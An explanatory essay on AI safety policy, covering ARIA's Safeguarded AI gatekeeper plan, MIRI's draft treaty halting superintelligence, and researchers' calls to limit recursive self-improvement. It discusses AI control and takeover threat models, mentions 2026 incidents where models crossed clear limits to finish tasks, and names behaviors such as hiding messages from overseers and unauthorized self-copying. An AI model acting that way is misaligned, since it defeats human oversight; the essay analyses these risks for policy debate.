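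Most of the results so far are theoretical. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* site lists 22 teams working on the mathematics of world models, specifications and proofs. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. It is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. ARIA does not appear to have demonstrated a gatekeeper controlling a powerful AI in a working supply chain or power grid. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

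### Why Dalrymple changed his plan

Dalrymple handed the programme to Ammann in 2026 and became its technical adviser. He still believes the method is technically feasible. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compared dangerous AI to uranium, which engineers can use safely inside a containment vessel. A superintelligence would work in a sealed environment on problems with exactly one correct answer. If asked to design a face mask, it would receive a ranked list of perhaps 50 criteria, so that only one design could be best, and it would have to prove that its answer was that design. It could refuse to answer, but it would have no freedom to hide a message or a flaw.

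He estimates that tasks suited to this treatment generate about 5–12% of GDP. That is a lot of useful work, but the figure also supports Hatfield-Dodds's objection that systems restricted in this way can't compete with general-purpose AI. Dalrymple thinks the science underlying the world models is mostly known at the scale of infrastructure, but that thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists might have to audit the models with AI's help.

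He no longer assumes that everyone with enough computing power would agree to use such a method. He thinks China's effort to make its own advanced chips has ended any realistic prospect of an agreement to slow down. He now expects some AI to go rogue and hopes that well-behaved AIs will use ARIA's tools to prove things to one another and cooperate against it.

That plan requires plenty of well-behaved AIs, and Dalrymple has become much more optimistic about getting them. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He discussed his reasons that month in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue with Vals published under his online name, davidad. He thinks today's models have learned enough about human values from human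 writing that further development will probably improve them, though he called the remaining risk "unacceptable". By the time of the podcast, his estimate was below 5%.

None of this optimism comes from progress on proofs, and not all researchers share it. Transformer quotes Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, as saying the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman.

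Dalrymple said on the podcast that if the world had to pause, researchers could use the time to prepare safety cases for narrow uses of AI where people can reliably audit the definition of a hazard. He doesn't expect them to get that time, because he thinks some companies and governments would rather race than have everyone slow down.

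## What would a halt involve, and why do its advocates say designs cannot replace it?

The pause that Dalrymple doesn't expect could last six months or several decades, depending on which proposal governments adopted. The first widely noticed proposal was for companies to stop temporarily. Later proposals would bar anyone from building superintelligence until the world meets certain conditions.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

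In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and that companies could keep existing products on the market. Bengio was among the first few hundred people to sign, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

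No pause followed. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected the letter to stop the companies, and described their executives as locked in a "race to the bottom". The letter did more for public debate. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the institute pointed to hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, though it is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused.

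In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which now has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The second condition would let the public refuse a superintelligence even if scientists considered it safe. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of respondents in the institute's polling agreed with the statement and 5% preferred the status quo.

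The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how governments would enforce the prohibition. It also covers only superintelligence, so companies could keep improving frontier models below that level. But nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligence, so a government that took the prohibition seriously would have to stop developers at some earlier point. Researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, have tried to specify that point. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a 15-article treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

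| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Large training runs, and research toward more capable general-purpose AI |
| Who would have to act | AI laboratories | Not specified | Governments, led by the United States and China |
| How long | At least six months | Until the conditions hold | No time limit, potentially decades |
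| What would end it | The passage of time | Scientific consensus and public support | A decision by the leading governments that the danger has passed |

### The terms of MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues would limit training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Under the draft, nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. Runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

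The main limit is lower than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. The researchers call their numbers best guesses, and they set this limit below the level at which they expected danger, to leave room for better algorithms. A separate limit of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of existing models. Governments can't take back the many models that companies have released for anyone to download, but they can try to prevent large improvements to them.

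To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so hobbyists could train small models but would struggle to exceed the main limit.

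Owners could keep their chips and continue to run existing models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would show whether the chips were training new models. Monitors could also require slow connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model takes much faster connections than running one, so this would effectively rule out training. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory.

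The draft also restricts research on better AI chips, on training methods that evade monitoring, and on ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. Countries would have to stop people from publishing, funding or teaching the most dangerous kinds of this research. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses such as drug discovery or climate modeling, and the coalition's technical body could approve larger training runs for activities it considered safe. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organizations.

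A country that broke the rules would usually face sanctions first. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, even in a country that never joined, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The attacker would have to state its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was gone. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It would still risk attack if it later tried to build superintelligence.

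Scher and colleagues say a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. They leave the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions open, but suggest waiting until researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to carry the work forward.

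They concede that no such agreement is politically possible yet. They suggest that the United States and China start by exchanging information and then notify each other before large training runs, so that both can test ways of verifying limits before relying on them.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think no project should proceed

Yudkowsky had given up on a technical solution arriving in time well before he called for a halt in a book. In April 2022, in what was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard", as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The argument that he and Soares made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has roughly this form:

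1. Developers grow AI models through training, and nobody understands how the finished models work inside.
2. Developers therefore can't reliably set a model's goals, and a superintelligence built this way would have goals that nobody intended.
3. A superintelligence pursuing such goals would kill everyone, either to remove a threat to its plans or as a side effect of them.
4. People could not recover from that failure and try again.
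5. So nobody should build superintelligence with present methods and understanding, however careful the project.

The first premise has the best support. Training sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers inside a model, and engineers cannot write a particular goal into them by hand. To support the second, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, part of their book's online supplement, they note that natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but even people who want many children don't care about exactly that. They expect a trained AI's goals to match what its developers rewarded about as loosely.

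The comparison with evolution shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how large it would be in AI. Developers can inspect a model, retrain it and choose its training data with a goal in mind, none of which evolution could do. The break-ins of 2026 showed models crossing clear limits to finish assigned tasks, which is weaker evidence than a model pursuing its own goals would be. The third premise depends on the reasoning about instrumental goals and on the assumption that people and other AI systems couldn't stop a superintelligence once it began to act.

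Even a sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review*, would add "probably" before "dies". The case for a halt can still hold with that change. If the second, third and fourth premises each had a 60% chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance of catastrophe would be about 22%. Scher and colleagues consider even 10% unacceptable, and point out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely. However, a lower probability makes a very long halt harder to justify, because the losses from waiting continue to grow.

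### Tools, proofs and Scientist AI

As of December 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to Scientist AI, but they have written about passive, tool-like AI and about formal proof.

In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that "passivity is in tension with usefulness". When AI models have acted a bit lazy, companies have retrained them to push harder, and tougher jobs such as developing medical cures will require more initiative. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they write that difficult science depends on tenacious people and institutions, and that they are "quite skeptical" that a mind could match humanity's achievements without some tenacity.

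Companies have trained models to be more persistent, but the claim about science is harder to assess. A tool could leave the persistence to the scientists using it, but then it could do only the work they could direct. Yudkowsky and Soares also base their answer about passivity on the fact that developers grow AI and can't robustly train any particular temperament into it. Bengio proposes changing the training, so their answer doesn't show whether his design would fail.

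They answer "No" to the title question of *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*. They think a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because any proof could rest on a mistaken picture of the world. Their example is an attack on computer memory called rowhammer. An engineer might prove from a circuit diagram that a program can't change a protected memory cell, but an attacker can disturb that cell electrically by rapidly changing the cells on either side. Hatfield-Dodds raised much the same objection to guaranteed safe AI.

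Yudkowsky and Soares also say they approve of society taking justified risks, and that their concern isn't a small risk that researchers have failed to rule out. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, in which nobody should be discussing faulty seatbelts. By that standard, ending a halt wouldn't require a proof that a new design is safe, but researchers would have to understand AI far better than they do now.

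A design also protects people only from systems that use it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without making others stop too, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

### Secret projects

Whether governments could enforce the agreement depends partly on how small a dangerous project can be. The second column below gives times from calculations by Scher and colleagues, and the third gives those times multiplied by 100.

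| H100 chips in a hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | 12 days | Very good |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 4 months | Probably good |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| Under 100 | 4 months or more | 32 years or more | May be poor |

A cluster of 1,000 chips might escape detection and could exceed the main limit in less than two weeks. But it would need years to go far beyond the limit, which would give spies and whistleblowers more time to expose it. The draft would offer asylum to people who report violations, and some people working on a secret project might fear it themselves.

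Inspectors' work is also easier because the supply chain depends on a few companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. But China is building its own supply chain, and smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into the country.

Under the draft, inspecting a suspected site requires the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each could still use its own intelligence agencies, and could leave the agreement if it thought the other was cheating.

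The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the main model for the draft, has kept the number of nuclear powers fairly low. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left it and built them despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues say the world can't allow even one such failure with superintelligence, which is why their draft includes military force. Threats of force are less convincing against a country with nuclear weapons, and the countries best able to build superintelligence have them. Between the United States and China, the agreement would depend mostly on both governments believing that the winner of a race to superintelligence would die too.

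### Better algorithms and AI researchers

A limit on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. Historically, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If a model takes C operations today, an equally capable one will take

C / 3ᵗ

after t years. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. To give the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

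This is why the draft restricts research, although its drafters say this is normally a bad idea. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments could keep track of many of them. A small group working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

The restrictions could be useful even if some research continued. If they slowed progress from a factor of three each year to a factor of 1.3, the model that needs 10²⁶ operations would take about 18 years to fit under the limit. But that assumes steady progress, and a single discovery could shorten the time considerably.

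Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is a more serious problem for the draft. The draft would let owners keep running existing models, and a model good at AI research could look for better algorithms without a large training run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models weren't obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence this way. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so an agreement signed today would also have to control how people use existing models. The MIRI researchers expected such control to require more invasive monitoring, and warned that it might become impossible if governments waited too long.

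### The benefits a halt would delay

In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the blogger Noahpinion compares people who refuse new technology for fear of extinction to hunter-gatherers too frightened of agriculture to try it. The comparison has some force because almost any powerful technology could have looked dangerous in advance. But a failed harvest didn't threaten every human group at once, and Yudkowsky and Soares aren't asking people to give up new technology in general.

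Advocates of a halt also reply that many benefits don't require superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute says in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that AI tools could help solve the world's most pressing problems. In *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer*, a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris points out that patients often can't get the new treatments already reaching the market. More intelligence wouldn't fix that by itself. Still, a system much better than people at biology might find treatments that narrower tools would miss, and the MIRI researchers accept that their agreement would mean giving up some valuable abilities.

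How long a halt could last and still save lives on balance depends heavily on the size of the risk. As a rough calculation, suppose a safe superintelligence would immediately end all death, which is about as favorable to speed as an assumption can be. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so about 0.75% of the people now alive would die in each year of delay. If building superintelligence today carried a 10% risk of extinction and a halt removed that risk completely, the halt could last up to about 13 years and still save more lives than were lost to the delay. At a 90% risk, it could last up to 120 years.

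This counts only people alive today. Anyone who gives weight to future generations would accept a much longer halt, because extinction would prevent all of them from being born. And if superintelligence would cure only some diseases, or cure them slowly, each year of waiting would do less harm. So a halt of several years is fairly easy to defend at a 10% risk, but defending one of several decades requires either a higher risk or some concern for future generations.

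### Power in the hands of the enforcers

An agreement strong enough to stop every country would give great power to the countries running it. Under MIRI's draft, only the Executive Council could amend the agreement, while other members could make recommendations. The council would review each attack on a data center only after the attack had begun. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block criticism of its own attacks. Governments would also gain new powers at home to track chips and question researchers.

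Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but argue that continuing on the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That comparison applies only if the superintelligence obeys someone. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about misalignment, nobody would control it, and the choice would be between abuse by the enforcers and extinction.

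Either way, the answer doesn't make the enforcers trustworthy. The MIRI researchers suggest narrow legal powers, international oversight and openness about how governments use them, but offer few details. The proposed inspections of chips and training runs are fairly limited, but the proposed restrictions on what people may publish and teach are more troubling, because officials would have to interpret them in secret if the research were too dangerous to describe.

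### Would one failure be final?

MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so a failure with a hostile one would be final almost by definition. Critics doubt that developers would reach superintelligence without useful practice. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay criticizing the book, describes a plan to control AI systems well enough to benefit from their work, especially on making the next generation safe. Developers could then correct many mistakes in systems too weak to kill everyone.

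In a passage from their book quoted in the discussion of *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to work out how to align a superintelligence would be too smart and dangerous to trust. A critic in the same discussion says it isn't obvious how hard it will be to get AI systems to follow instructions. If it turns out to be easy for systems of roughly human ability, they might be trustworthy enough to help.

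The break-ins of 2026 give the critics some support, because they involved models that people could still stop, did limited damage and led companies to change their methods. But such lessons help with a superintelligence only if it fails in similar ways. A weak model may behave well because misbehavior would achieve nothing, and researchers can't safely test what a much stronger one would do if it could take control. Scher and colleagues accept that automating alignment research might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

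## Do the scientists themselves treat the two as rivals?

The scientists mostly don't treat the two remedies as rivals. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark have each helped propose a safer kind of AI, and all three also want binding limits. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt and don't back any design. The two groups disagree about when limits should start, who has to prove that a system is safe, and how far to trust an untested design.

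### What each scientist now recommends

Bengio told the United Nations Security Council on September 23, 2026, that governments should license frontier AI, as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and make developers carry liability insurance. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to deploy. Bengio also asked countries to work together on AI that is "safe by design, guaranteed by international agreements". He didn't explain how agreements would guarantee this, but a treaty could require everyone to use a safe design.

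Yoshua Bengio doesn't think a technical solution would be enough. In January he told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and that LawZero would have to keep its work from becoming "a tool of domination".

Two weeks after the Security Council meeting, Bengio appealed to the companies' staff in an open letter in Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He says he doesn't expect sufficient government regulation in time. He also thinks safety teams inside the companies aren't slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He rejects the argument that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement before China, since he thinks neither country is prepared to build AI safely. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's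 work, but he writes that it lacks time and people.

Geoffrey Irving partly agrees about the companies' staff. He was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and has co-founded a non-profit called Resolution. In a June interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said many safety researchers would do more good in governments or non-profits, because the companies already have plenty. But he thought it would probably be bad if they all left at once. Bengio concedes in his letter that people inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders don't.

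Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though he says it could take 10 to 20, and he wants governments to slow AI development now. He describes three levels of action. First, any country can strengthen its own defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Second, when a company is about to train a very dangerous model, a pause of a few months could free staff and computing power for safety work and allow time to use safer algorithms that run two to ten times slower. The third and most ambitious level is a treaty for a longer slowdown or pause across several countries.

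Irving doesn't back a single design. Resolution plans to combine mathematics with small experiments that imitate the problems of superhuman AI. One of his ideas is to train AI systems to expose one another's tricks. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as US Senate majority leader watched senators leave the chamber and called the vote when those still present favored his side. An equally skilled rival would have pointed out the trick, and the Senate could have changed the rule.

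Russell puts the responsibility on governments. In February he said it is a dereliction of duty for them to let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). He believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to disarm but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

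Russell thinks companies should have to prove that their systems are safe, but "safe" is very hard to define for a machine with so many uses. He therefore proposes behavioral red lines, which are specific things an AI must never do, such as copy itself without permission, pose as a human or advise terrorists on biological weapons. A red line gives a developer something definite to prove, much like the safety specification in guaranteed safe AI. Some red lines are easier to make precise than others, since a program can detect unauthorized copying far more reliably than it can recognize a terrorist.

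Russell also signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, but he reads it as a set of conditions for going ahead rather than a ban. He compares himself to someone who keeps nuclear reactors from exploding, whom nobody would call a nuclear power skeptic.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, signed the same statement (BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*). In April 2026 he told a UN conference that a car with no brakes is in trouble on a hill, but one with no steering wheel is in even more trouble. He called AI a very fast car with no steering wheel and said regulation must provide one (UN News' *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*). The comparison suggests that he cares even more about directing AI than about slowing it.

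Hinton has also suggested designing AI differently. In August 2025 he proposed giving it something like maternal instincts, because a baby's influence over its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He said he didn't know how to do this technically.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, has made some of the most specific demands. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) calls for licensing before development and before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. Under his proposal, countries would bar companies that fail to meet basic safety requirements from their markets. He adds that people can build "controllable AI tools" for science and medicine.

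Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Aguirre signed a statement against Anthropic in November. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark accuses the company of warning the public about uncontrollable AI while telling investors that recursive self-improvement is its competitive advantage. In the same piece, Aguirre says Anthropic should stop immediately and push for laws that make its competitors stop too.

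| | Design backed | Limits backed | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Scientist AI | Licensing, liability insurance, incident reporting and a slowdown | Independent experts accept that a system is safe to train and to deploy |
| Russell | Assistants that are uncertain what people want | Behavioral red lines; no superintelligence yet | Companies prove safety, scientists are convinced and the public accepts it |
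| Hinton | AI that cares for people, with no method yet | Regulation, a prohibition on superintelligence, and ways to pause automated AI research | Scientific consensus and public support, for superintelligence |
| Tegmark | Systems with proofs of safety | Curbs on recursive self-improvement; a prohibition on superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support, for superintelligence |
| Aguirre | Controllable tools | Licensing, liability and a halt to recursive self-improvement | Companies guarantee control and safety before development and before release |
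| Yudkowsky and Soares | None | A worldwide halt | Researchers understand AI far better than they do now |
| Irving | A range of research, including theory | A slowdown now, and a treaty if possible | A stronger case that safety methods work above human level |

### What changed their minds

In his October letter, Bengio says he played down his colleagues' warnings for a long time because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a fix. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 convinced him that the field was much further along than he had assumed, and that nobody knew how to control what it was building.

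Russell's view changed earlier and more gradually. In the first edition of his textbook, in the 1990s, he asked what would happen if AI researchers succeeded, but he assumed they would find safeguards once the risks became visible. During a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014, he began to see how a route to human-level AI might emerge. He then began to take the question of control seriously and to work on it himself.

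Bengio has since become more hopeful about design but no less worried about the race. In October he wrote that he had "never been more confident" of a path to controllable AI, in a letter that also calls for a slowdown. Dalrymple sees less danger in letting companies continue because he is optimistic about the models they already build. Bengio is optimistic about a method that the leading companies aren't using, which gives him a reason to want them to wait.

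### Slowing without stopping

Many people inside the companies now hold a middle position. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers argue that society may need to buy time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that the tools would have to verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to every company at once. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the statement and the reactions to it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

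The signers asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, which helped the statement attract people who disagree about what should happen next. One signer from OpenAI opposes stopping, while another, Micah Carroll, says the world may soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Other signers include Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the off-switch paper with Russell. By one early count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

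Soares called it progress, but only "decent by the standards of 2024". He pointed out that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90%, and that a bridge would be closed immediately over a disagreement like that. He also doubted that the security measures and oversight mentioned in the text would help once recursive self-improvement was really under way. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that wording too, but thought many people would not have signed if the text had included the word "stop".

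By September some company leaders wanted to slow down immediately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, though progress would "still seem fast". He said the previous few months had convinced him, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably. Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for the slowdown.

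Altman and Amodei spoke at the same Security Council meeting as Bengio. Altman told the council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). Bengio agreed about the danger but rejected the companies' excuse that they would slow down if they could. He told the council that they can slow down, but that nobody should count on them to do so.

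The following day, three civil-society groups published a statement titled "As countries come together on AI, we urge limiting recursive self-improvement". Its signers want governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. Governments would use those limits to set a common threshold, which independent experts would verify (AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026)). An independent authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems met safety requirements, including systems used only by their own staff. Auditors would choose what to test and could publish their findings. Governments would also prepare ways to shut systems down in a crisis.

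This is stricter than the July statement, because it calls for a binding limit instead of the means to impose one. It is much narrower than MIRI's draft treaty, since companies could keep improving their models as long as the models stayed below the threshold. The signers include the Future of Life Institute and two researchers who have worked on safer designs, Omohundro and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the off-switch paper.

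Four days later, Hinton and Bengio joined scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in a paper on the same danger. More than 20 researchers wrote it in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. They warn that AI able to do AI research could make years of progress in months or less, because developers can run many copies of it at once. If that AI matched experts, a single developer might have the equivalent of millions of top researchers. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

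According to the paper, such an explosion is far from certain, because shortages of computing power, slow training runs or tasks that are hard to automate could prevent it. The paper calls for governments to be able to see how far automation has gone and to pause or slow it, and for mandatory incident reports and independent evaluators (Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*).

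People who disagree about almost everything else can most easily agree on limiting recursive self-improvement. A limit would leave existing products on the market and address what most worries both the companies and their critics. But they don't all want the same limit. Aguirre wants a halt now. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's second essay on the subject, in November, proposes a speed limit to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement, alongside risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. AI already does a quarter of one company's research under light supervision. A strict halt could forbid that work, while a rule against full automation might let the company automate much more.

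The speed limit would also have to be severe to be useful in the worst case. Olson describes a scenario in which a year's worth of advances takes only weeks. If the advances took four weeks, halving the speed would give governments eight weeks to respond. The limit would have to cut the speed by a factor of 13 to spread them over a year.

### Which step comes first

The July signers would first create the means to slow AI development and decide later whether to use them. Irving and Amodei would slow down now and use the time to improve safety. Bengio and Aguirre would require companies to get permission before they train the next dangerous system. Soares wants the world to stop before AI research gets out of control.

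Preparing first makes sense if nobody can trust a slowdown without verification. It becomes risky if the acceleration starts before the verification system is ready, and Hinton, Bengio and their coauthors warn that "the window for action may close". Irving thinks agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and political leaders, might be enough to slow development substantially. If he is right, a slowdown could begin without an elaborate verification system, though the agreement would be easy to break once one member suspected another of cheating.

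Irving also thinks waiting would sacrifice less than people fear. Businesses have barely begun to learn how to use existing models, so he expects strong economic growth from them even if all new training stopped. He would rather have the extra time, though he accepts that more capable models would do more good.

### Who has to prove what

Bengio, Russell and Aguirre would all put the burden of proof on the developer. The July statement doesn't assign it to anyone, so by default companies could keep going until a government found enough evidence to intervene. When the evidence is poor, the outcome depends on that default. Suppose half the experts who examine a planned training run put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the other half put it at 20%. The run wouldn't start under Bengio's rule, because the developer hadn't convinced them. It would probably go ahead under the July signers' approach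 while the government tried to work out who was right.

Bengio's rule would also apply to his own project, Scientist AI. A small prototype could pass easily, since it couldn't do much damage, but LawZero would struggle to show that a very capable version was safe to train while the design's main premises remain untested.

Bengio writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", and Russell has said that the acceptable risk of human extinction is probably zero. If they mean this literally, no design could meet their standard, even with a proof of safety. Yudkowsky and Soares, who accept that society should take justified risks, would then be less demanding. Bengio and Russell more likely mean that the risk should be extremely small, but a regulator would need to know how small.

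### How far to trust an untested design

Irving and Amodei have disagreed about this for years. Irving recalls that they sketched the question on blackboards when both worked at OpenAI, in about 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on good behavior would generalize to more good behavior as developers scaled it up. Irving expected something to change when models became more capable than the people supervising them, and all the data comes from before that change.

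Irving's doubts come partly from his work at DeepMind in about 2022 on Sparrow, a chatbot trained mainly to answer factual questions. It had become fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After developers trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote horribly racist poems. Irving accepts that better models generalize better, but he thinks companies rely on this too much.

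The disagreement matters because it determines how much confidence a passed test justifies. Suppose a design has a 50% chance of being safe at superhuman levels, and a safe design would pass tests on weaker models 99% of the time. If an unsafe design would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the design's chance of being safe to about 95%. But if the dangerous behavior appears only in stronger models, an unsafe design might pass 80% of the time, and a pass would raise that chance only to about 55%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because they would probably miss the same faults.

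Amodei gives more weight to what developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. That is reasonable for faults developers can see. Irving agrees that the companies' mixture of training, supervision by other models and monitoring could work, but he says nobody has a strong argument that it will.

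The same problem affects Scientist AI and Russell's assistants, whose supporters would also have to infer how stronger systems will behave from weaker ones. To address it, Bengio would change the training so that it doesn't reward the unwanted behavior. Irving wants more theory, because mathematics might show how a method would behave at levels of capability that no experiment can yet reach. He doesn't expect a complete proof of safety, and thinks Resolution could learn a lot from failures. If researchers showed that a popular approach can't work above human level, companies would know to drop it, and governments could have a reason to slow down.

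## Do safer designs need a halt, and would a halt let them be built?

Researchers can work on a safer design without a halt. But the design has to be ready before someone builds an uncontrolled superintelligence, and companies have to be willing to use it.

### What LawZero can afford

LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026, when Bengio spoke to Wiblin. In September the Canadian and German governments awarded it C$300 million (US$216 million), according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), though LawZero (2026) describes the commitment as "up to" that amount. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing facilities in Canada.

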